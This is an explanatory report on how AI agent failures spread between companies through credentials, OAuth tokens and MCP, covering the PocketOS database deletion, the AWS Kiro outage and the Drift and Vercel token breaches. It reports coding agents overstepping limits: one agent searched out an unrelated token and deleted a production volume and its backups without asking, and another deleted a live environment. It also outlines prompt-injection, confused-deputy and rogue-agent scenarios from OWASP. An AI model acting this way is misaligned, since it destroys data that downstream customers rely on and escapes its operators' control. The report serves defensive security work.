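# How failures in AI agents spread between connected systems and companies: login faults, misconfiguration and the controls that limit them

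## What is an AI agent, and how does it get into other systems?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The language model only produces text. In a chatbot, a person reads that text and decides what to do about it. In an agent, some of the text consists of commands that other software executes, for example to search a mailbox, update a database, change a setting in a cloud account or pay a bill.

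Other companies hold much of what an agent works on. A manufacturer may keep its books with an accounting provider, its mail with Microsoft or Google and its money with a bank. To act in any of these systems, the agent needs a credential, which is a secret (a password, key or token) that proves identity or grants permission. Once the agent has a credential, a fault in the agent or in the permissions someone gave it can damage companies that never dealt with the agent.

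### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's goal is to pay every approved invoice due this week. It can reach the company mailbox, an online accounting service and the bank.

The model starts from a block of text that contains the goal and a list of tools, each with a short description. It produces a request to use one of them, for example to search the mailbox for new invoices. The model can't open the mailbox itself, so a program around it, called the client, attaches a credential to the request and sends both to the mail service. The mail service checks the credential, runs the search and returns twelve invoices, which the client adds to the model's text. The model then picks the next tool, perhaps a lookup of the purchase order behind the first invoice. This loop repeats until the client sends the bank a request to pay $4,180 into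 a particular account.

Each result feeds the next choice, so a figure misread in the second step is still there in the ninth. The bank receives only a credential, an amount and an account number. It can check that the credential is valid and covers payments, but not whether the invoice was genuine or the model read it correctly.

### Logging in without a password

The bank's check has two parts. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. An agent can pass the first and fail the second. For example, the accounting service may recognize the agent but still block it from changing a supplier's bank details.

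The crudest way to let the agent in would be to give it the finance manager's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out why this is a bad idea for any outside application. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit how long the access lasts. Cutting off one application means changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposes everything the password protects. OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, lets a user authorize one application to act in another without sharing a password. For the invoice agent, a grant runs like this:

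1. The client sends the finance manager's browser to the accounting provider's authorization server, the machine that issues permissions, along with a list of what it wants to do.
2. The manager logs in there and approves. The client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client proves its own identity to the authorization server and exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the permission.
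5. The client attaches the token to its requests to the accounting service.
6. The accounting service validates the token and, if it covers the request, does the work.

The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the set of actions and resources it permits. A scope might allow reading invoices but not creating payments. Often the authorization server also issues a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without the manager present. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents can keep working across several systems long after the user has left the screen. They therefore rely heavily on refresh tokens. Depending on the provider's limits, one click may still produce valid tokens months later.

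Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, as a cinema ticket does. If the invoice agent writes its token into a log file, anyone who can read the file can do what the agent can do until the token expires or somebody cancels it.

Some agents run without a person logging in. An agent that pays bills overnight usually has a service account, which is an account that belongs to a program. OAuth supports this through what Hardt calls client credentials. The software authenticates as itself and uses permissions that an administrator chose earlier, so no approval screen appears when it runs.

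### The common plug

Developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of an agent with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, replaced much of that work with one standard. A service, or someone acting for it, runs an MCP server that offers a list of tools, and any MCP client can call them. In the July 2026 version, a call is a single web request containing the tool's name and arguments. An example published with that version calls a tool named "search" to look for otters (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A call to make a payment would look much the same, with a supplier and an amount as the arguments.

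The protocol's maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives 400 million and a fourfold rise within the year. These figures show wide use, but they can't be used to count agents because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. More concretely, the director of AI strategy at Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

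MCP builds its logins on OAuth, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Where a server supports it over the web, the client has to send a bearer token with every request, and the server has to check that the authorization server issued the token for that server. It may not accept tokens meant for other servers or pass them along. This check doesn't verify who is presenting the token, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the service it was issued for. Servers that run on the agent's own machine should instead skip the OAuth procedure and use credentials stored in the machine's settings.

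When a server refuses a request, it returns a status code. Code 401 means that the token is missing, expired or otherwise invalid, and code 403 means that the token is valid but its scopes don't cover the request. (The official label for 401 is "Unauthorized", although the usual problem is authentication.) After a 403, the server should list the scopes the operation needs, and the client should request a new token covering those and all the scopes it requested before. Including the earlier scopes keeps the agent from losing access partway through a task, but the agent's access tends to grow over a long task because the procedure never removes scopes.

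The invoice example already involves four parties: the manufacturer, the firm that sells the agent, the accounting provider with its authorization server, and the bank. Tabata describes arrangements like this, with several clients, servers and authorization servers spread across different organizations, as typical of MCP.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

An agent may also split its job among sub-agents. John Sotiropoulos co-leads work on agent security at OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. His January 2026 slides, *Agentic Security*, describe the usual layout, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, distributes tasks to sub-agents. Some systems create sub-agents automatically as needed. The manufacturer's orchestrator might have one sub-agent read the PDFs, another match them to purchase orders and a third make payments.

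Permission then passes along a delegation chain, from the finance manager to the orchestrator and from there to each sub-agent. Giving every sub-agent the same token is the easy engineering choice, but it lets the PDF reader make payments when it only needs to read. Under the principle of least privilege, each sub-agent should have a separate token with only the permissions its task needs. OAuth supports this by letting a client use its refresh token to obtain access tokens with a narrower scope than the original grant, but someone still has to decide what each sub-agent needs and build the system that way.

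### What can spread

Suppose an administrator ticks the wrong box, and the payment token covers all of the manufacturer's bank accounts instead of one. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system more open, or a program more powerful, than its owner intended. Even before any money moves, the mistake has increased the blast radius, which is everything that one faulty or compromised component can affect. A cascading failure is a failure in one component that causes failures in others that depend on it, and even a small error can spread far this way. An agent that wipes a large database with one command has a large blast radius, but there is no cascade if nothing else relies on the database.

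Authority, wrong information and loss of service can all travel between connected systems, and they call for different remedies.

Access spreads when a credential works somewhere, or for someone, its owner did not intend. In a hypothetical example from Sotiropoulos, a coding agent holds a powerful token for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. During a handoff, the token leaks to an orchestrating agent that should have had few rights. An attacker then sends the orchestrating agent a crafted request, and it makes a private repository public or deletes it. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its access in this way a confused deputy.

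Wrong information can spread between agents without a stolen credential. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where one agent passes on an erroneous output and the next accepts it as valid input. If the PDF reader misreads $4,180.00 as $418,000, the payment agent may send the larger sum, and every login check will pass because the agent has a valid token and is acting within its scope.

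Loss of service spreads when something that others depend on stops working. If the accounting provider's authorization server goes down, the agent cannot renew its token, invoices go unpaid, and a supplier with a strict credit policy may hold back the next delivery. Wrong information can also cause outages. In another of Sotiropoulos's constructed cases, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert as fact, and their automatic responses shut down systems that were not under attack.

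Cancelling the token stops the first kind of spread but does not correct a false figure already in the ledger. An attacker or a typing error can start any of these kinds of spread.

### OWASP's ten categories

The best-known attempt to sort these risks is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. Its codes begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative. Applied to the invoice agent, they look roughly like this:

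| Code | Category | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Text hidden in a supplier's PDF gives the agent a different aim |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses its permitted clean-up tool on records the company still needs |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The PDF reader inherits the payment token, and someone exploits it |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The connector to the accounting service comes from a tampered package |
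| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | A script from an attachment runs on the agent's machine |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | A false account number sits in the agent's notes and steers later payments |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges an approval message between two sub-agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A misread amount passes from matching to payment to cash planning |
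| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The manager approves a fraud because the agent's summary looks convincing |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent makes payments outside its task and reports that all is well |

ASI03 and ASI08 matter most for failures that spread. Sotiropoulos defines ASI03 as when "an agent inherits more authority than it should have", and *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) links it specifically to delegation chains. ASI08 covers a single fault or malicious event that spreads across linked agents and does more harm as it goes. SC Media reports that OWASP's symptoms of ASI08 include rapid propagation and "cross-tenant spread", where a problem spreads from one customer of a shared service to another. Authority falls mainly under ASI03, while wrong information and loss of service both fall under ASI08, which is one reason to distinguish the three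 when reading about "cascades".

OWASP drew on the judgment of more than 100 researchers and practitioners to classify these risks, but the list does not measure how often each failure happens or how much harm it causes. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) described the list as built on real incidents rather than theory. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, only partly supports this, because it links a named incident or exploit to just six of the ten categories, which do not include ASI03 or ASI08.

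*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 public reports of agent failures and vulnerabilities. It uses OWASP's categories as a search index, "not as a severity score or an estimate of real-world risk". Of the 451 records that fell within the scheme, 350 had more than one code, so adding up the codes would count many events more than once. The registry also includes 92 failures with no attacker, which is useful because OWASP's list mostly describes attacks. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes OWASP's categories as hard to turn into specific controls.

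### When nobody is keeping track

"Immature governance" is the usual phrase for companies whose rules don't yet cover everything their agents do. For the invoice agent, this could mean that someone in finance connected it with her own login, and the IT department has no inventory of agents. She has since moved to another department, so the agent has no named owner, though its refresh token still works. Somebody reviewed its permissions once, on the day it started, when it only read invoices, and it was given permission to make payments later. Its logs are incomplete. The bank's records show a service account, the accounting provider's show the finance employee's name, and neither contains the text that led the model to choose a payment.

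Security specialists often report such gaps but seldom quantify them. Keren Katz, who co-led OWASP's list and manages AI security at the vendor Tenable, said that companies face attacks on agents "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies of four allied countries also describes the one-time review, in an invented case of a procurement agent much like this one. TechRepublic notes that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, so a log entry in the finance manager's name may record an action by either the manager or the agent.

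## How can an agent do serious damage with no attacker involved?

On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Nobody had broken in or asked the agent to delete anything. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that lets a language model, in this case Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, write code and run commands.

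A day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, responded with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about how much of it was Railway's fault.

Sources also differ on the date. Crane puts the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway's April 23 announcement, which makes it April 24. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page gives the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, gives April 27.

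### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched for a Railway credential to do this and found a token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

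The agent then sent Railway a single command, "volumeDelete", with the token and the volume's ID. The bearer token and the request were both valid, as they would have been from one of Crane's own scripts. But the ID belonged to the production volume, which held the live data. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The backups attached to the volume were deleted too, and by Crane's account the whole thing took nine seconds. The newest copy he could still restore was three months old.

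Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls the reply a confession, which is too strong, because a model explaining an earlier action generates new text from the conversation so far, and its explanation can fit the facts without describing what caused the action. This explanation fits the facts, since the command included a volume ID but no environment.

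The reply also listed the rules the agent had broken, and many news reports repeated the list. The one specific rule it quoted bans destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a database volume, though the agent should plainly have asked first. Anyone who relies on written rules like this has to anticipate each kind of damage.

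### Saturday morning at the rental counters

The next day, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had lost reservations and new customer accounts from the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

This was a cascade in the strict sense, because the rental firms depended on PocketOS. None of them had chosen to use Cursor or Railway. Restoring the old backup got the software running again, but firms that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database while the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

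When Crane published, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Much of the coverage dates from that period, and the OECD entry still lists "significant data loss", which is out of date. On April 27 Crane posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described it as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data again. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says the recovery took two days, whereas TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* says Cooper helped restore the data within an hour. Both could be right if the hour began when Cooper stepped in. The lasting harm was a weekend without current records and a lot of manual work, rather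 than the permanent loss Crane first reported.

### Crane's charges against Railway

Railway tokens give different levels of access, so Crane's most quoted claim, that "every token is effectively root" (gives unlimited control), was wrong. The January 2026 version of Railway's *Public API Reference* lists three types of token. A personal token gives access to everything its owner can access, a team token to one team's resources, and a project token to only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab adds OAuth as a fourth option, for outside applications. Crane's token was the broadest type.

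His claims about what a token could do once it was inside were better supported. Railway limited where a token could act but not which actions it could take. The user mariocodesforfun asked on Railway's forum whether read-only access existed and was told that tokens inherit the user's own access. Someone else later asked in the same thread for a read-only token, for more peace of mind when using AI agents. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

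Both sides agree on the facts about the missing confirmation step. Railway (2025) introduced a way to restore deleted volumes in August 2025; until then, deletion was final. A person who deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, now had 48 hours to restore it. The API never got the same delay. Abdelwahab says this is because deployment scripts rely on the API to do what they request. That is a fair reason not to add a confirmation prompt, which would stall a script that runs overnight, but keeping the deleted data for two days would not interfere with the script.

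Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of the backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concludes that Railway kept them on the same disk as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the recovered data came from. This mattered little to Crane that weekend, because he could not reach any recent copy himself and Railway could not promise him one.

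### Which single change would have been enough?

If the agent had stopped to ask, it would have prevented all the damage, including the outage. Making sure an agent asks is also the hardest change to guarantee. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Software around the model can instead force the agent to ask. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Cursor's documentation from June 2026, two months after the deletion. In Cursor's "Auto-review" mode, commands on an approved list run at once, and other shell commands run in a restricted space where possible. A classifier checks the rest and can allow a command, send the agent back to try something else, or ask the user. The "Run Everything" mode skips all these safeguards. Crane doesn't say which mode PocketOS used. Even a classifier might have missed this command,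 which looked like an ordinary web request with one destructive word inside it.

Keeping the token off the disk was the easiest fix available to PocketOS. It would have stopped the agent unless the agent found another credential.

A narrower token, the remedy most commentators proposed, would have helped less than it seems. A project token tied to staging could not have touched the production volume. But Crane's token was for managing web addresses, and a business's important addresses mostly point at its live service. The narrowest token for that job would probably have been a production token, and with no limit by type of action, it could probably have deleted the production volume as well. Crane needed a token that could only edit addresses, which none of Railway's three ordinary types offered.

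If the deletion had been delayed, Crane could have reversed it the same afternoon, because he was already contacting Railway within ten minutes. The delay would not have stopped the agent, and PocketOS might still have gone offline for a while. A delay also works whichever token the agent finds and whatever its reason for using it, provided someone notices in time.

A nightly backup stored where the token could not reach it would not have prevented the loss, but it would have limited it to a day of bookings at most. Crane blames Railway's design for the three-month gap, with some justification, but PocketOS could have kept its own recent copies elsewhere. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, a Railway customer reported adding a second backup on top of the standard ones after reading Crane's post.

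Of the five, delayed deletion looks like the best single choice because it requires the least from everyone else, but only Railway could make that change. PocketOS could have removed the token or kept its own backups, and either step would have spared the rental firms most of the trouble.

### What Railway changed

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. It announced the change on May 1 in *Changelog #0288* (2026), writing that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common command for sending web requests). Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

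Tokens have changed more slowly. By August, Railway was advising customers to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job", but its guidance still distinguished the three ordinary types by how much they can reach, not by what they can do there. Until November, only the person who had created a workspace token (the current name for a team token) could see or cancel it. Railway then let administrators see and cancel every such token in their workspace (*Changelog #0315*, 2026), which helps when a token's creator has moved on or forgotten about it. Shortly before that change, Railway had cancelled every existing token after an unrelated attack in October (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

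Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API. Users log in through the browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. These improvements address the way this agent got in. He also claims that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but an agent can still pick the wrong tool, and one that can also run commands on a developer's machine can bypass the MCP server.

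### Thirteen hours at AWS

The other much-discussed case is smaller, and its details are less clear. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an outage in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had chosen to delete the environment and rebuild it. Engineers routinely do this with test systems, which they can rebuild from configuration files, but a live system is down until the rebuild finishes.

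The newspaper also reported that AWS treated such agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS normally required it.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters and called it brief, but Amazon has not given its own figure to compare with the reported 13 hours. The outage was limited in scope on either account, and neither describes other systems failing as a result.

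Amazon's statements are less consistent about a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Yet it had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and its statement to The Decoder mentions safeguards added after "these events", in the plural. Most likely, something did happen, but Amazon doesn't count it as an AWS outage.

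### Was it the AI or the engineer's permissions?

Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected", and that this was a problem of access control and not of AI autonomy. This is compatible with the newspaper's report, because an engineer can have too much access while an agent makes a bad choice with it. In its rebuttal, Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, but it did not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

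Amazon's other defense was that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". Kiro's documentation only partly supports this. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, the default mode is Autopilot, which applies file changes immediately, without review, but shell commands need approval unless the user has put them on a trusted list. Kiro's *Autopilot* page, however, includes running commands among the things the agent can do without approval at each step. "Any action" was therefore too broad, at least for the later version, though an approval rule for commands could well have covered a deletion like this one.

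The trusted list is also easy to get wrong because Kiro checks only the beginning of each command against it. A developer who trusts everything that starts with "npm", a common tool for installing code packages, also trusts whatever follows on the same line.

So either an engineer approved the deletion or the settings allowed it without approval. "User error" is a reasonable description if someone read and approved the request, but the published evidence somewhat favors the second explanation. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

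The Decoder finds it telling that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems only after the outage. This is weak evidence against Amazon, since a company that believed an engineer had too much access would also add peer review. On the available facts, the outage resulted from both the permissions that allowed the deletion and the agent's choice to carry it out.

Everyone in these disputes blames permissions. Amazon has reason to protect Kiro because it sells the product, and Crane was preparing a case against his cloud provider and had already contacted lawyers. But commentators with less at stake agree. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, for example, concludes that prompts can guide an agent but permissions determine what damage is possible.

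An agent's permissions limit the worst damage it can do, but the expected damage also depends on how often it does something destructive. It is roughly the chance of a wrong action multiplied by the harm the permissions allow. Amazon's point that a person could have made the same mistake addresses only the harm, not the chance. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no counts. Railway takes the opposite view. Abdelwahab says agents work faster than people, take more steps, and often fail to distinguish "production" from "staging". He also says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. If he is right, a permission that was tolerable for a careful engineer becomes riskier when an agent inherits it, even if no setting changes. To settle the disagreement, we would need to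 know how often agents and engineers with the same access delete the wrong thing, which neither company has shown.

A better model would reduce the chance of a wrong action, but Crane was already using Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the middle of that month, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

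The damage sometimes starts with a human error. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to remove. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the checks that should have caught the mistake.

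In other cases the agent only gives advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, including four severe ones within a week. An internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it, according to CNBC, which Nolan cites. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented that incident, because the engineer made the change.

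In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show weeks before its release. The backup system also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. That may well be correct, since somebody had to give the agent access, but it doesn't explain why the agent deleted the season.

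## How do an agent's credentials carry a breach from company to company?

The token that Cursor found at PocketOS was in PocketOS's own files. A company that buys a ready-made agent usually leaves its tokens with the vendor, because the vendor's servers send the requests. The firm that sells the invoice agent, for example, might hold tokens for the mailboxes and accounting systems of several hundred manufacturers. Anyone who copies those tokens can read every manufacturer's records, even if the manufacturer's own security is excellent.

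Vendors can't protect an agent's tokens the way they protect passwords. They can store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that can verify a login but is very hard to turn back into the password. A hashed token would be useless to the agent, which has to send the original with each request. Vendors can encrypt tokens instead, but their software still needs the key, and an intruder who controls the software can often get the key too.

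A stolen bearer token works as well for a thief as for the vendor, so the thief's requests look legitimate. The thief also skips the login page and never has to enter a password or a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that the access these tokens give survives a password change and that companies rarely review it. The thief's requests may still come from an unusual place or ask for an unusual amount of data, but someone has to be watching for these signs.

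### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought it the year before, according to The Record. Drift connects to a company's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support tickets.

The break-in began on March 22, 2025, five months before Salesloft noticed it. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarizes the findings of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Between March and June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs GitHub runs automatically. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' systems.

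The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that nobody knew how the attacker had entered the GitHub account, and the published findings don't show how they got from GitHub to AWS. A cloud key left in the code could plausibly have given them access, since Mandiant's clean-up included replacing secrets found there, but Salesloft hasn't confirmed this.

The attacker began using the tokens on August 8. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the attacker's queries, which are much like those a reporting tool might run. One set counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Another query retrieved the names and contact details of the 20 users who had logged in most recently, and another retrieved up to 10,000 support cases.

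Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed timeline from a victim. The company, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites, used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact it. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on August 12 and listed the types of record it held. Over the next two days, the attacker studied how Cloudflare's support staff handled cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. After nearly 48 hours with no activity, the attacker ran a single query on August 16 to count the cases. The next day, the attacker switched to a new internet address and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

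Google's researchers concluded that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After each export, the attacker searched the stolen text for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyze data. Support tickets can contain credentials because customers paste keys and logs into them when something isn't working. Cloudflare searched its stolen tickets and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity. The break-in at a chatbot company therefore put Cloudflare customers at risk if they had pasted tokens into tickets, even if they had never heard of the chatbot company.

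### The revocation and what it missed

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. They notified Cloudflare three days later, six days after its data was stolen. Salesloft said at the time that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

On August 28, Larsen and colleagues corrected this, reporting that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. They now advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic then found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes. Nobody had notified Elastic, which started looking only after the public reports.

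Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys and had to revoke those keys themselves through each service. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until September 5, the day Salesloft took Drift offline, but its public summary doesn't specify what the attacker did after August 20. Drift came back online on September 16.

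Containing the theft also disrupted service. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance there. Sales teams that had lost no data could no longer import records or see up-to-date forecasts.

Google told The Hacker News in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed an impact. Okta later wrote in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that attackers had compromised the applications of "700+ entities", dropping "potentially". Google's figure is better read as an estimate of how many companies were exposed. The number that lost data probably lies between that figure and the 22 confirmed cases.

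Gainsight, one of the victims, sells software for keeping track of customers and held tokens for its clients' Salesforce accounts. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Gainsight acknowledged on September 3 that attackers had breached it with tokens from the Drift theft. That autumn, attackers used Gainsight's own tokens in the same way. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms' Salesforce instances* (2025) cites a Google researcher who counted more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed 285, and said it had got into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. Gainsight's earlier admission makes this link believable, though extortionists have reasons to exaggerate.

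### Vercel, April 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai, a small company that makes AI agents, released an "AI Office Suite" in which agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. The agents could also act in a user's other applications, through a connection service provided by another company. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this.

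The break-in at Context.ai probably began with malware on an employee's computer. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* reports that the computer was infected in February 2026 with Lumma Stealer, which copies saved passwords and login tokens. The browser history showed searches for Roblox cheats, a common source of such malware. Hudson Rock, which sells data on these infections, had held the stolen credentials for more than a month before the breach became public. It considers the link "highly probable", partly because it had no record of any other infection at the company. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, which goes further than Hudson Rock's own claim. Context.ai had not disclosed how the intruder got in as of April 21, according to Arcade (2026), a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services.

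In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It did not realize the intruder had probably also copied users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment could not disable those copies, because Google decides whether a token for a Google account is still valid.

Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, where one login opens several services, or passwords found in the employee's email.

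Inside Vercel's systems, the attacker read customers' environment variables. These are settings a program loads when it starts, often including database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" so that no one could read it back later, but the attacker could decrypt the unmarked ones. Trend Micro points out that variables were unmarked by default, so a developer who added a password without noticing the option left that password readable.

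Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19. It first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more after a wider search of its logs. It also found some accounts with signs of a separate compromise that apparently didn't start at Vercel. It closed the incident on October 16 and has not published the total number of affected customers. Its investigation with GitHub, Microsoft and others found no tampering with the free software it maintains, which many websites are built on. A malicious update to that software could have done far more harm.

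Trend Micro first dated the start of the intrusion to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On April 21, it corrected the start to February 2026, which reduced that time to about two months. The earlier date doesn't fit the stolen tokens, because Context.ai didn't release the Office Suite until June 2025.

At least one stolen key may have been circulating before Vercel announced the breach. Andrey Zagoruiko, a Vercel customer, reported that OpenAI had warned him on April 10 about a leaked API key that he said existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro stresses that this is one person's report. It also doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

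### How the two cases compare

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Path between companies | Salesloft to Drift's customers, and sometimes on to their customers | Context.ai to Vercel to Vercel's customers |
| Tokens needed | One for each company the attacker entered | One employee's token was enough to enter Vercel |
| First known break-in to response | About five months, to the revocation | About two months, to Vercel's disclosure |
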